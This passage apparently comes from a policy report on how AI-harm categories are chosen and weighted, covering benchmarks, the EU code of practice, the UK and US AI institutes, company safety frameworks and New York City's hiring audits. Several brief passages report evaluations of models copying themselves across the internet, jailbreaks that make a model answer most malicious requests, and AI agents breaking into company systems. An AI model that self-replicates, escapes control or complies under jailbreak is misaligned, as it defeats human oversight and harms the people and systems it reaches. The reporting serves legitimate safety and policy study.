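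The formula leaves out severity, so it doesn't show that sexual content is the greater harm. One successful request for help with an attack could do more damage than thousands of sexual stories. An evaluator who used exposure alone would give very little weight to self-harm, which made up only 0.05 per cent of the requests.

In a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers, Yu and colleagues combined the quality of each model's replies with estimates of how many teenagers use it for advice and how common and how serious each problem is. For suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good reply in 12.5 per cent of cases. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because ChatGPT accounted for an estimated 59 per cent of use and Claude for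 3 per cent.

This comes close to weighting by expected harm, and it gives a different picture from the failure rates. But it depends on several uncertain inputs, including an assumption about how often teenagers ask for advice. Yu and colleagues offer the result as a guide to priorities and say it does not estimate how many teenagers came to harm.

### How two published scores combine categories

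Anyone who publishes an overall score also has to decide how much each category counts. MLCommons, for its AILuminate benchmark, and the Future of Life Institute, for its AI Safety Index (latest edition July 2026), decide this differently.

| | AILuminate | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the categories | An open working group, by consensus | The Institute, which took some indicators from other organisations |
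| Weights between categories | Equal, at one twelfth each | Equal, at one sixth for each domain |
| Weights within a category | Equal for every prompt | Left to each reviewer |
| Part played by AI companies | Some of their staff helped to design the benchmark | They may answer a survey about their practices |

The AILuminate working group included people from companies that build chatbots. Ghosh and colleagues include staff of Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Intel alongside academics and independent researchers. One of the three chairs came from Google, and the others from Stanford University and TU Eindhoven. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) also names Microsoft and civil society representatives. Company staff therefore had a chance to steer the list of hazards. They also had relevant knowledge, and a list of members can't show whether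 anyone used their place to keep out a costly category.

MLCommons now offers the safety test in English, French and Chinese, and it has kept the same 12 hazard categories for a draft benchmark that measures resistance to jailbreaks. The categories do not include bias, so neither test measures it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. An overall grade therefore depends on how hostile the prompts are as well as which hazards they cover.

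When categories have equal weights, a subject's share of the score also depends on how the group divided the categories. AILuminate has separate categories for sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and sexual content, which together make up a quarter of the score. Advice about elections, finance, health and law falls into one category, which makes up a twelfth. If the group had split that category into four and kept equal weights, advice would have made up about 27 per cent of the score instead of 8, even if nobody thought bad advice had become more harmful.

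The AI Safety Index has 37 indicators. For the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute added two to the "Current Harms" domain, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use of AI. The domain now has nine indicators instead of seven, but still makes up a sixth of the overall grade. If reviewers weighted the domain's indicators equally, user privacy's share of the overall grade would have fallen from about 2.4 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

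Because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers can't find out how much weight privacy actually gets. Not all seven reviewers grade every domain, so one person's views may have more influence in some domains than in others. Letting reviewers choose their own weights has an advantage over AILuminate's fixed weights, since a reviewer can treat a fatal incident as far more serious than a missing watermark. The Institute acknowledges that this makes grading somewhat less consistent and that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably affect their judgments.

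The choice of domains also reflects the Institute's mission of reducing large-scale risks. One domain, "Existential Safety", covers how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from future AI. The Institute says that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address this subject, and it justifies the domain by citing researchers who consider such planning urgent. One of the ten indicators under "Information Sharing" is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company that publishes a great deal about its models but opposes such a ban could therefore lose marks for information sharing. The Institute has stated this priority openly, and companies have no duty to follow its index. The index would raise a question of capture if the Institute persuaded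 a regulator to adopt the same priorities against the public interest.

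## How the EU code of practice chose its four compulsory risks

The drafting history of a compulsory list can help explain why a category gets little attention, because it shows when the category was dropped and who asked for its removal. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI went through three published drafts before the final text appeared in July 2025. The first two drafts required developers to assess their most advanced models for large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft made this assessment optional, and the final text kept it optional. Four compulsory risks remain: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

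### What signing the code means

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the systemic risks those models pose. It presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act describes these duties in a few lines, and the code sets out one detailed way of fulfilling them.

Signing the code is voluntary, so the four risks are compulsory only for developers that sign. A developer that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Act, but can argue for its own list of risks. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than developers who show compliance in other ways. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, and the drafters expected a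 harmonised standard to replace it.

This arrangement gave the large developers some bargaining power during drafting, because a code that none of them signed would have achieved very little.

### Who wrote it, and who had access

The Commission appointed thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and about 1,000 participants could comment on their work (Euronews, 2025). The Commission's AI Office chose the experts partly for their independence, which included having no financial interests at stake. Nine of them wrote the chapter on safety and security. They included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about catastrophic risks from AI, and Anka Reuel, who later led the study of how much developers publish about social harms. Participants sent in 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

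The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) confirms that companies that build models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The most detailed account of the workshops is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, based on a joint investigation with LobbyControl. Both organisations campaign against corporate influence on politics, so the account is partisan, and some of its sources were anonymous participants, but much of it is specific enough to check.

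According to the report, fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops. About 350 other organisations could not attend. The report's sources said the organisers had promised to share minutes of the workshops but did not. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them, and officials normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant recalled the organisers saying at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

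In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, which was true by headcount. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the process could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had a contract with Microsoft to promote its Copilot assistant to French companies. Another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, counted Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said that the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters, work that could influence which arguments the chairs noticed. However, Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted,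 said that such ties to technology companies are not automatically a conflict of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the groups planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions.

### Four versions of the list

The table shows the status of the main risks in each of the four texts. "Optional" covers several wordings, all of which leave the developer to judge whether the risk is systemic.

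| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
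| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| Privacy | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Environment | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The first draft listed six risks that signatories had to treat as systemic, but let them identify others, such as major accidents or large-scale privacy violations. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) turned those examples into a separate list of "additional risks for consideration". Accounts differ on when the two-tier list first appeared because the first draft already separated compulsory risks from optional ones. Corporate Europe Observatory dates the split to the second draft, which introduced the two formal lists.

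Discrimination remained after that split. The second draft defined it as harm from a model's own tendencies, and gave the example of models used in high-stakes automated decisions about large numbers of people. The definition excluded deliberate misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. The chairs also published the considerations they had used to choose the compulsory risks. These included whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, whether the harm could be fast or irreversible, whether major international frameworks recognised it, and whether developers could assess it.

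Three months later, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration". Signatories had to select a risk from that list only if they could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

The move also reduced the work developers would have to do on discrimination. For every compulsory risk, they had to define risk tiers (levels of danger that help determine whether a model is acceptable) and make their best efforts to measure the risk numerically. The third draft made tiers optional for other risks where they might not be appropriate.

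The definitions of the risks that stayed on the compulsory list also changed. In the third draft, harmful manipulation included large-scale fraud. The final definition covers the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers, and no longer mentions fraud.

### What the final text still requires on fundamental rights

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, kept discrimination off the compulsory list but strengthened the procedure for optional risks. A signatory must now go through these steps:

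1. Compile a list of risks that the model could pose and that could be systemic. The list must draw on five broad types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. Non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material are among the examples that signatories must use.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk. To be systemic, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Possible sources include discriminatory bias and capabilities that could cause serious and persistent violations of fundamental rights.
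3. Decide which of these risks are systemic, and describe the process in a report to the AI Office.

If a developer decides that discrimination is a systemic risk for its model, it takes on most of the duties that apply to the four compulsory risks. It must write scenarios, run up-to-date evaluations, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and hold back the model unless the risk is acceptable. The main concession is that it may use another standard of acceptability if measurable tiers don't suit the risk.

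But a developer can also put discrimination on its initial list and then conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The code would then require it to describe how it reached that conclusion, but not to run any discrimination tests.

Fundamental rights also appear in one compulsory risk, harmful manipulation, whose definition mentions exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics. That definition might cover a model that could help a campaign manipulate millions of voters through their religion, but it would not cover a model that ranks women's job applications below men's, because nobody is being manipulated.

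The final text is stronger than the third draft in some respects. It requires signatories to work through the fundamental-rights examples and adds a reference to capabilities that could violate those rights. The drafters made these changes after civil society groups protested against the third draft, so company lobbying may not have been the only influence on the text.

### The request from Google and Microsoft

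After the second draft, Google and Microsoft each sent lobby papers to EU member states. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which obtained the papers, report that both companies used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The third draft made that change.

The campaign groups conclude that the two companies coordinated their positions in detail. Identical wording is good evidence of a common source, but a trade association or law firm could have given both companies the sentence. Coordination would not be improper, and civil society organisations also wrote joint letters.

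According to the groups, the papers also argued that the code's requirements went beyond the Act and would hold back innovation. The first argument is a legal one, and the chairs had to consider it regardless of who made it, because a code for complying with the Act could not properly add new obligations.

The American government was also pressing the Commission. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that European regulation could kill AI. His speech came early enough to have influenced the compulsory list, though it was about regulation in general. The US Mission to the EU later sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, but press reports of it date from late April, more than a month after discrimination was dropped from the list.

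### The case for the shorter list

The chairs removed discrimination and other risks, but described some of them as serious in their notes on the third draft. They gave two reasons for leaving these risks to other rules.

One reason was the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks *specific* to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The Act defines those capabilities as ones that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. On the chairs' reading, a risk that older or weaker models pose just as much does not qualify. For example, a small, outdated model used to sort job applications could discriminate because of prejudice in its training data, but a weak model would be of little help in designing a biological weapon. The compulsory list should therefore contain dangers that appear, or become much greater, as models reach the frontier.

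The chairs also applied this reading where it would limit the rules in other ways. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called specificity to frontier capabilities the core of the definition. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about five to fifteen companies, and they urged the Commission to adjust the computing threshold before it covered hundreds of models. On this view, the chapter set demanding rules for a few companies and a few unusual dangers, so a long list of compulsory risks would have suited it badly.

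The other reason was overlap with existing law. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, which a company selling a hiring tool must follow whichever model it uses. The General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data, and the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act regulate online platforms. Discrimination usually happens when someone uses a model to make a decision, and that person or company may be better placed to test for it than the developer. Requiring both to test for it could waste effort that the developer might otherwise spend on dangers no other law covers.

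The legal question also predates the third draft. In a note printed in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that the meaning of systemic risk must be the same for all developers, including those that don't sign the code. It suggested that parts of the risk list might belong in official guidelines instead. The chairs therefore had a reason to re-examine the list even if no company had complained about discrimination.

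### Objections to the chairs' reasoning

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit, had objected to the list since the first draft. CDT (2024) complained that the draft put bias and discrimination last and defined them narrowly, despite extensive research on bias in existing models, and left privacy violations and sexually abusive content off the main list.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) responds to both of the chairs' reasons. It cites research on a US dialect, which found that larger models understood the dialect better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. If discrimination gets worse in some respects as models become more capable, it is at least partly connected with high-impact capabilities. This doesn't fully answer the chairs, because a risk can grow with capability without being specific to frontier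 models. The final text treats that specificity as an essential feature of systemic risk and growth with capability as a contributing one.

The Act's definition also gives the critics some support, because it includes negative effects on fundamental rights and a model's reach, meaning how widely people use it. If thousands of companies build hiring and lending software on one model, a single bias can spread to all of them, which was one of the second draft's examples. The chairs give more weight to the word "specific", while the critics emphasize "reach" and "fundamental rights". The text supports both readings, and only a court could settle the question for good.

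CDT argues that other EU laws do not cover fundamental-rights risks that arise in the model itself. A company that buys access to a model usually can't inspect its training data or retrain it, so the company may find a bias but be unable to remove the cause. In an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, civil society organisations also objected to leaving assessment to companies further down the supply chain.

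The overlap argument also doesn't fully fit the final list. The chairs made manipulation a compulsory risk even though the AI Act bans some manipulative AI practices, and the third draft's definition of harmful manipulation refers to the Commission's guidelines on that ban. They could reply that manipulation passes the specificity test and discrimination fails it, but then specificity, more than overlap, would explain why they treated the two risks differently.

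Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, objected that the third draft would let developers decide for themselves what counted as foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament, including negotiators of the Act, told Virkkunen of their "great concern". Reporters Without Borders left the process. Others stayed because they feared the text would become weaker without them, although their participation also helped make the text look legitimate.

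Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, objected instead that three of the four remaining risks are hard for open developers to assess. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't easily see what people do with it. The first draft had acknowledged this difficulty with a question about how such developers could monitor models after release. If Hugging Face is right, the shorter list could favour large companies that keep their models closed, much as costly banking rules favoured large American banks. Hugging Face was also invited to the provider workshops, so the companies with special access did not all want the same thing.

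### How far the record supports a charge of capture

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture has three requirements. There must be a public-interest argument that evidence could overturn. Policy must have shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. The industry must also have acted in ways that intentionally helped to cause the shift.

CDT's argument comes close to meeting the first condition. CDT says the public needs developers to test for discrimination because other laws leave a gap, a claim that could prove wrong if regulators managed to correct biased models under those laws. The argument would be stronger with an estimate of the harm at stake. The chairs' risk lists contain no such estimates either, so readers can't tell from them whether removing discrimination made the list match expected harm better or worse.

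The second condition is at least half met, because the text moved between drafts to the position Google and Microsoft had requested. Whether it also moved away from the public interest depends on the unresolved dispute about other EU laws.

The evidence is weakest for the third condition. If the campaign groups describe the papers accurately, the companies wanted the change and acted to get it. But the companies sent the papers to national governments, and the chairs wrote the drafts. The chairs met both government representatives and the companies, so the request could have reached them through either, but there is no published evidence that it changed their minds. In their notes, the chairs credit stakeholder feedback for restoring the name "loss of control", but give only the legal reasons for the shorter list.

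Difficulty of measurement is a poor explanation for dropping discrimination from the compulsory list, because representation and toxicity was the most heavily tested area in Rauh and colleagues' count. The chairs' own views do not easily explain the change either, since they had made discrimination compulsory in two drafts. Their criteria in December 2024 already included specificity to high-impact capabilities, and discrimination still made the list. In March 2025 they gave that same criterion as a reason for the shorter list. Either pressure or a closer reading of the law could explain this reversal. The chairs' warning that the second draft was unfinished, and that they might not yet have examined every part of it, makes the legal explanation more plausible.

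The companies did not get everything they wanted. Agence Europe reported that CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, still called the final code disproportionate and thought its copyright chapter had worsened. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, was more positive. CCIA Europe's complaints are weak evidence of the code's independence from industry, since a lobby group has reason to call any rule a burden. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that the three companies named in its title signed.

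The record therefore gives reason to suspect capture but doesn't prove it. Minutes of the provider workshops, governments' comments to the chairs and the 336 responses to the second draft could show whether the companies' request made a difference. Even if it did, the capture would be weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the code still makes developers assess four serious risks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

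Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers and fine those that break the rules, including developers that never signed the code.

For discrimination, much depends on the reports that signatories send to the AI Office before releasing a model. Each report must describe how the developer looked for risks to fundamental rights, and the AI Office can compare companies' approaches. If one developer treats discrimination as a systemic risk and another rules it out for a similar model, officials have grounds to ask why. Outsiders are less able to make these comparisons because the full reports aren't public.

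The AI Office could also give discrimination more weight without rewriting the code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with its guidance. The dispute over the code's legal basis has continued. A member of the European Parliament complained about possible discrepancies between the Act and the code, and the European Ombudswoman then asked the Commission for clarification, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The chairs recommended reviewing the code about every two years, which would put the first chance to reconsider the compulsory list in mid-2027.

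## How governments and companies have added and dropped categories

The drafters of the EU code published every version of their list, so outsiders could see when they dropped discrimination from it. Most priorities change less formally, when a minister announces a new remit or a company posts a new edition of its safety policy. But the earlier text is usually still available, and comparing it with the new one shows who made the change, what reason they gave and whether they cited any evidence about harm.

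### The UK institute drops bias

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, officials promised that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave four priorities for its early evaluations:

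- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, weapons or disinformation
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation and effects on democracy
- the strength of the safeguards on AI systems
- loss of control

Ministers expected this list to grow. In 2024 they announced £8.5 million in grants to expand the institute's work on AI's effects on society. The grants could fund projects to curb fake images and misinformation, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*.

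On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government promised work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office. It said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Freedom of speech had not been among the four priorities of 2023, so ministers were partly ruling out something the institute had never planned to emphasise, which hints at a political message but does not prove one.

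Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Neither remark fits the 2023 list well. Both would make sense if the institute had done little work on bias in practice. The announcement would then have changed its stated priorities more than its testing.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the change "brings us into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute." He cited no poll or consultation. Even a good poll might have done little to support his claim, because people can think that bias is a serious harm and still expect some other body to deal with it.

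Kyle's other reasons were more substantial. His department was already addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. He also reported a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. This is evidence about the risks the institute kept, but he offered none about the harm done by bias, so he did not compare the two in the letter.

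There is still a good case for the decision. The 2023 paper argued that only governments can test for some national security risks, because the tests require secret knowledge, and that the institute should do research that others can't or won't do. Academics and companies can test for bias without secret knowledge, and Rauh and colleagues' count shows that they often do. But the institute sees models before their release, which outsiders seldom do, and neither programme in Kyle's letter obviously replaces that access.

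Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, doubted that the government still had a plan for these harms. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checker Full Fact called the decision a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

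### Who might have influenced the minister

The government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, responded that safety evaluation must be "insulated from industry partnerships". Khlaaf's warning was mainly about the use of AI in defence. A different government unit had arranged the partnership, which covered the use of AI in public services and science. There is no published evidence that Anthropic asked the institute to stop work on bias.

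Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, suggested that the Trump administration was another influence. President Trump had just rescinded his predecessor's order on AI, which covered civil liberties among other things. Days before Kyle's announcement, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. Meyer thought Kyle's talk of helping to "unleash AI" echoed Vice President Vance's speech in Paris. The British government gave reasons for not signing that included a lack of clarity about global governance. The timing makes American influence plausible, but a government that wanted growth and good relations with Washington might have made the same decision without any pressure.

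### What the UK institute tests now

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, written after the name change, lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute therefore kept manipulation, under "human influence", and some work on how AI affects the economy and society. Bias, discrimination and privacy do not appear in any of the six headings. On the day of the change, Meyer reported that the institute had stopped watching societal risks, and apparently loss of control too, but this turned out to be too sweeping.

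The institute chooses areas where AI could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, where the most advanced capabilities increase the danger, and where a government body is best placed to help. Discrimination could meet the first condition but less clearly meets the second, much as it less clearly met the EU chairs' requirement that a risk be specific to frontier models.

According to the agenda, the AI Security Institute had built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations and a set of 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows success on its self-replication tests rising from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, though the institute had not seen models try to copy themselves spontaneously. It has also published large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. In June 2026 it released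 a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask.

Security and control dominate the institute's most recent work. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, reportedly beat its most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks (Kovacs, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, 2026). On 29 November the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read the letter to a parliamentary committee (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

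The institute can set its own agenda only as far as developers cooperate, because it has no legal power to demand their models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute regained access after 17 days. During that period, a foreign government limited what British officials could test before release, regardless of which harms they wanted to study.

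### What Washington removed and what it added

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, reorganized the American AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. A month later the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

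That framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The 2023 edition listed environmental damage among AI's possible harms and asked organisations to prioritise diversity and inclusion in their risk work. It also listed fairness, "with harmful bias managed", as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. The White House justified the deletions by saying AI should protect free speech and pursue objective truth, free from ideological bias. It offered no evidence that the deleted subjects cause little harm. The instruction to delete references to diversity policy did not cover the passage on harmful bias, so NIST could follow it and still advise companies to check a hiring tool for discrimination.

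The same plan created a new category by directing CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, including for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American ones. One of them, DeepSeek V3.1, did so in 5 per cent of its English replies and 12 per cent of its Chinese replies, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

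Inaccurate and misleading political claims are misinformation by most definitions. This means the administration removed misinformation as a general subject from one document while ordering tests for misinformation from a single source, the CCP. Measuring a model's agreement with the CCP doesn't show whether it repeats propaganda from another government or an American party.

The results also vary a good deal by language. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which covers CAISI's next test, found that this model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI agreed with about 26 per cent of CCP talking points when asked in Chinese but 7 per cent in English. (CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these figures aren't comparable with DeepSeek's.) *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study by the testing company Vals AI, found that some Chinese models readily criticise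 their government. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

NIST gave some evidence of exposure to the narratives. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025, while Kimi K2 Thinking had attracted few users. But NIST did not estimate harm from the narratives, and said only that censorship "may pose" risks. Its security results are more clearly connected to harm. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

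American developers stood to gain from an unfavorable official report on a Chinese rival, and Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. But the White House ordered the tests, and had its own reasons for wanting them.

### American testing in late 2026

CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The recent work that NIST lists includes assessments of two Z.ai models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using an AI system. Comparing U.S. and Chinese AI capabilities remains a large part of the center's work. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the frontier.

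Hacking has also become a higher priority. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing these abilities in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. Self-reinforcing alarm could explain that timing, but so could a sensible response to new evidence of harm.

Outsiders can't examine the reasoning, because the administration has kept the framework secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit. In November PBS News' *AP sources*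 (2026) carried an Associated Press story that officials had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. If the story is right, political priorities could now reach the testers without any public text for outsiders to compare.

### Companies disagree about persuasion

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they promise if a model acquires them. A capability on the list can delay a release, but the ordinary company rules that cover unlisted capabilities rarely do.

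OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. The company rated models from low to critical in each category, and promised to release only those that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored medium on persuasion and low on the other three, so its overall rating was medium.

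OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. The new edition also required the harm in a tracked category to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that slowly shifted millions of people's political views would probably not meet those conditions, however much it damaged an election. OpenAI published no comparison of the harm from persuasion with the harm from the categories it kept.

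Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The term covers the misuse of a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways likely to cause severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. Another possible reason is that Google had signed the EU code, which two months earlier had made harmful manipulation a risk that signatories must assess. OpenAI signed too, so it still has to assess manipulation under the code.

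The table compares the frameworks in force at the end of September 2025, just after Google DeepMind's change.

| Category | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Included | Included | Included |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Under research | Included | Included | Not included |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Included | Under investigation, with no set threshold | Included |
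| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Included | Included | Not included |
| AI that undermines human control | Under research | Included, with an exploratory approach | No separate threshold | Not included |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Removed | Included | Not included | Not included |
| Discrimination, privacy, environment | Not included | Not included | Not included | Not included |

Anthropic said it left persuasion out of its commitments because the subject was not yet well enough understood. Measurement theory would predict that reason, but persuasion can be measured at least to some extent, since the UK institute has run large experiments on it. A shared industry interest doesn't explain the omission any better, because it would have pushed Google DeepMind in the same direction as the other companies.

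The bottom row is easier to explain. These frameworks are about catastrophes, as is California's SB 53, and companies can test for discrimination under other policies. Narrowing a private framework isn't capture, because it involves no public decision.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 narrows the category of harm it was written to address. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

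The bill that council members introduced in 2020 would have required audits to assess compliance with the city's employment discrimination law, which covers age, disability and many other characteristics. The version they passed in 2021 requires tests only for sex and for race or ethnicity, the categories that large American employers already report to the federal government. The text of the 2021 law includes no reason for the change. The Center for Democracy and Technology objected at the time that the narrower audits would miss other kinds of discrimination.

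The central calculation is simple:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. The ratio for women is 0.75, and the employer must publish it, though the law sets no minimum ratio. If the same tool selects 40 per cent of applicants under 40 and 10 per cent of those over 50, the ratio for the older group is 0.25, but the audit does not have to include it. Age discrimination remains illegal, but rejected applicants cannot rely on the audit to find out about it.

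Ease of measurement partly explains this. Employers had a standard form for recording sex and race, whereas disabilities vary widely and many applicants don't disclose them. The explanation is weaker for age, which is easy to record and group. Lobbying could also have narrowed the bill, but the two texts can't show whether it did.

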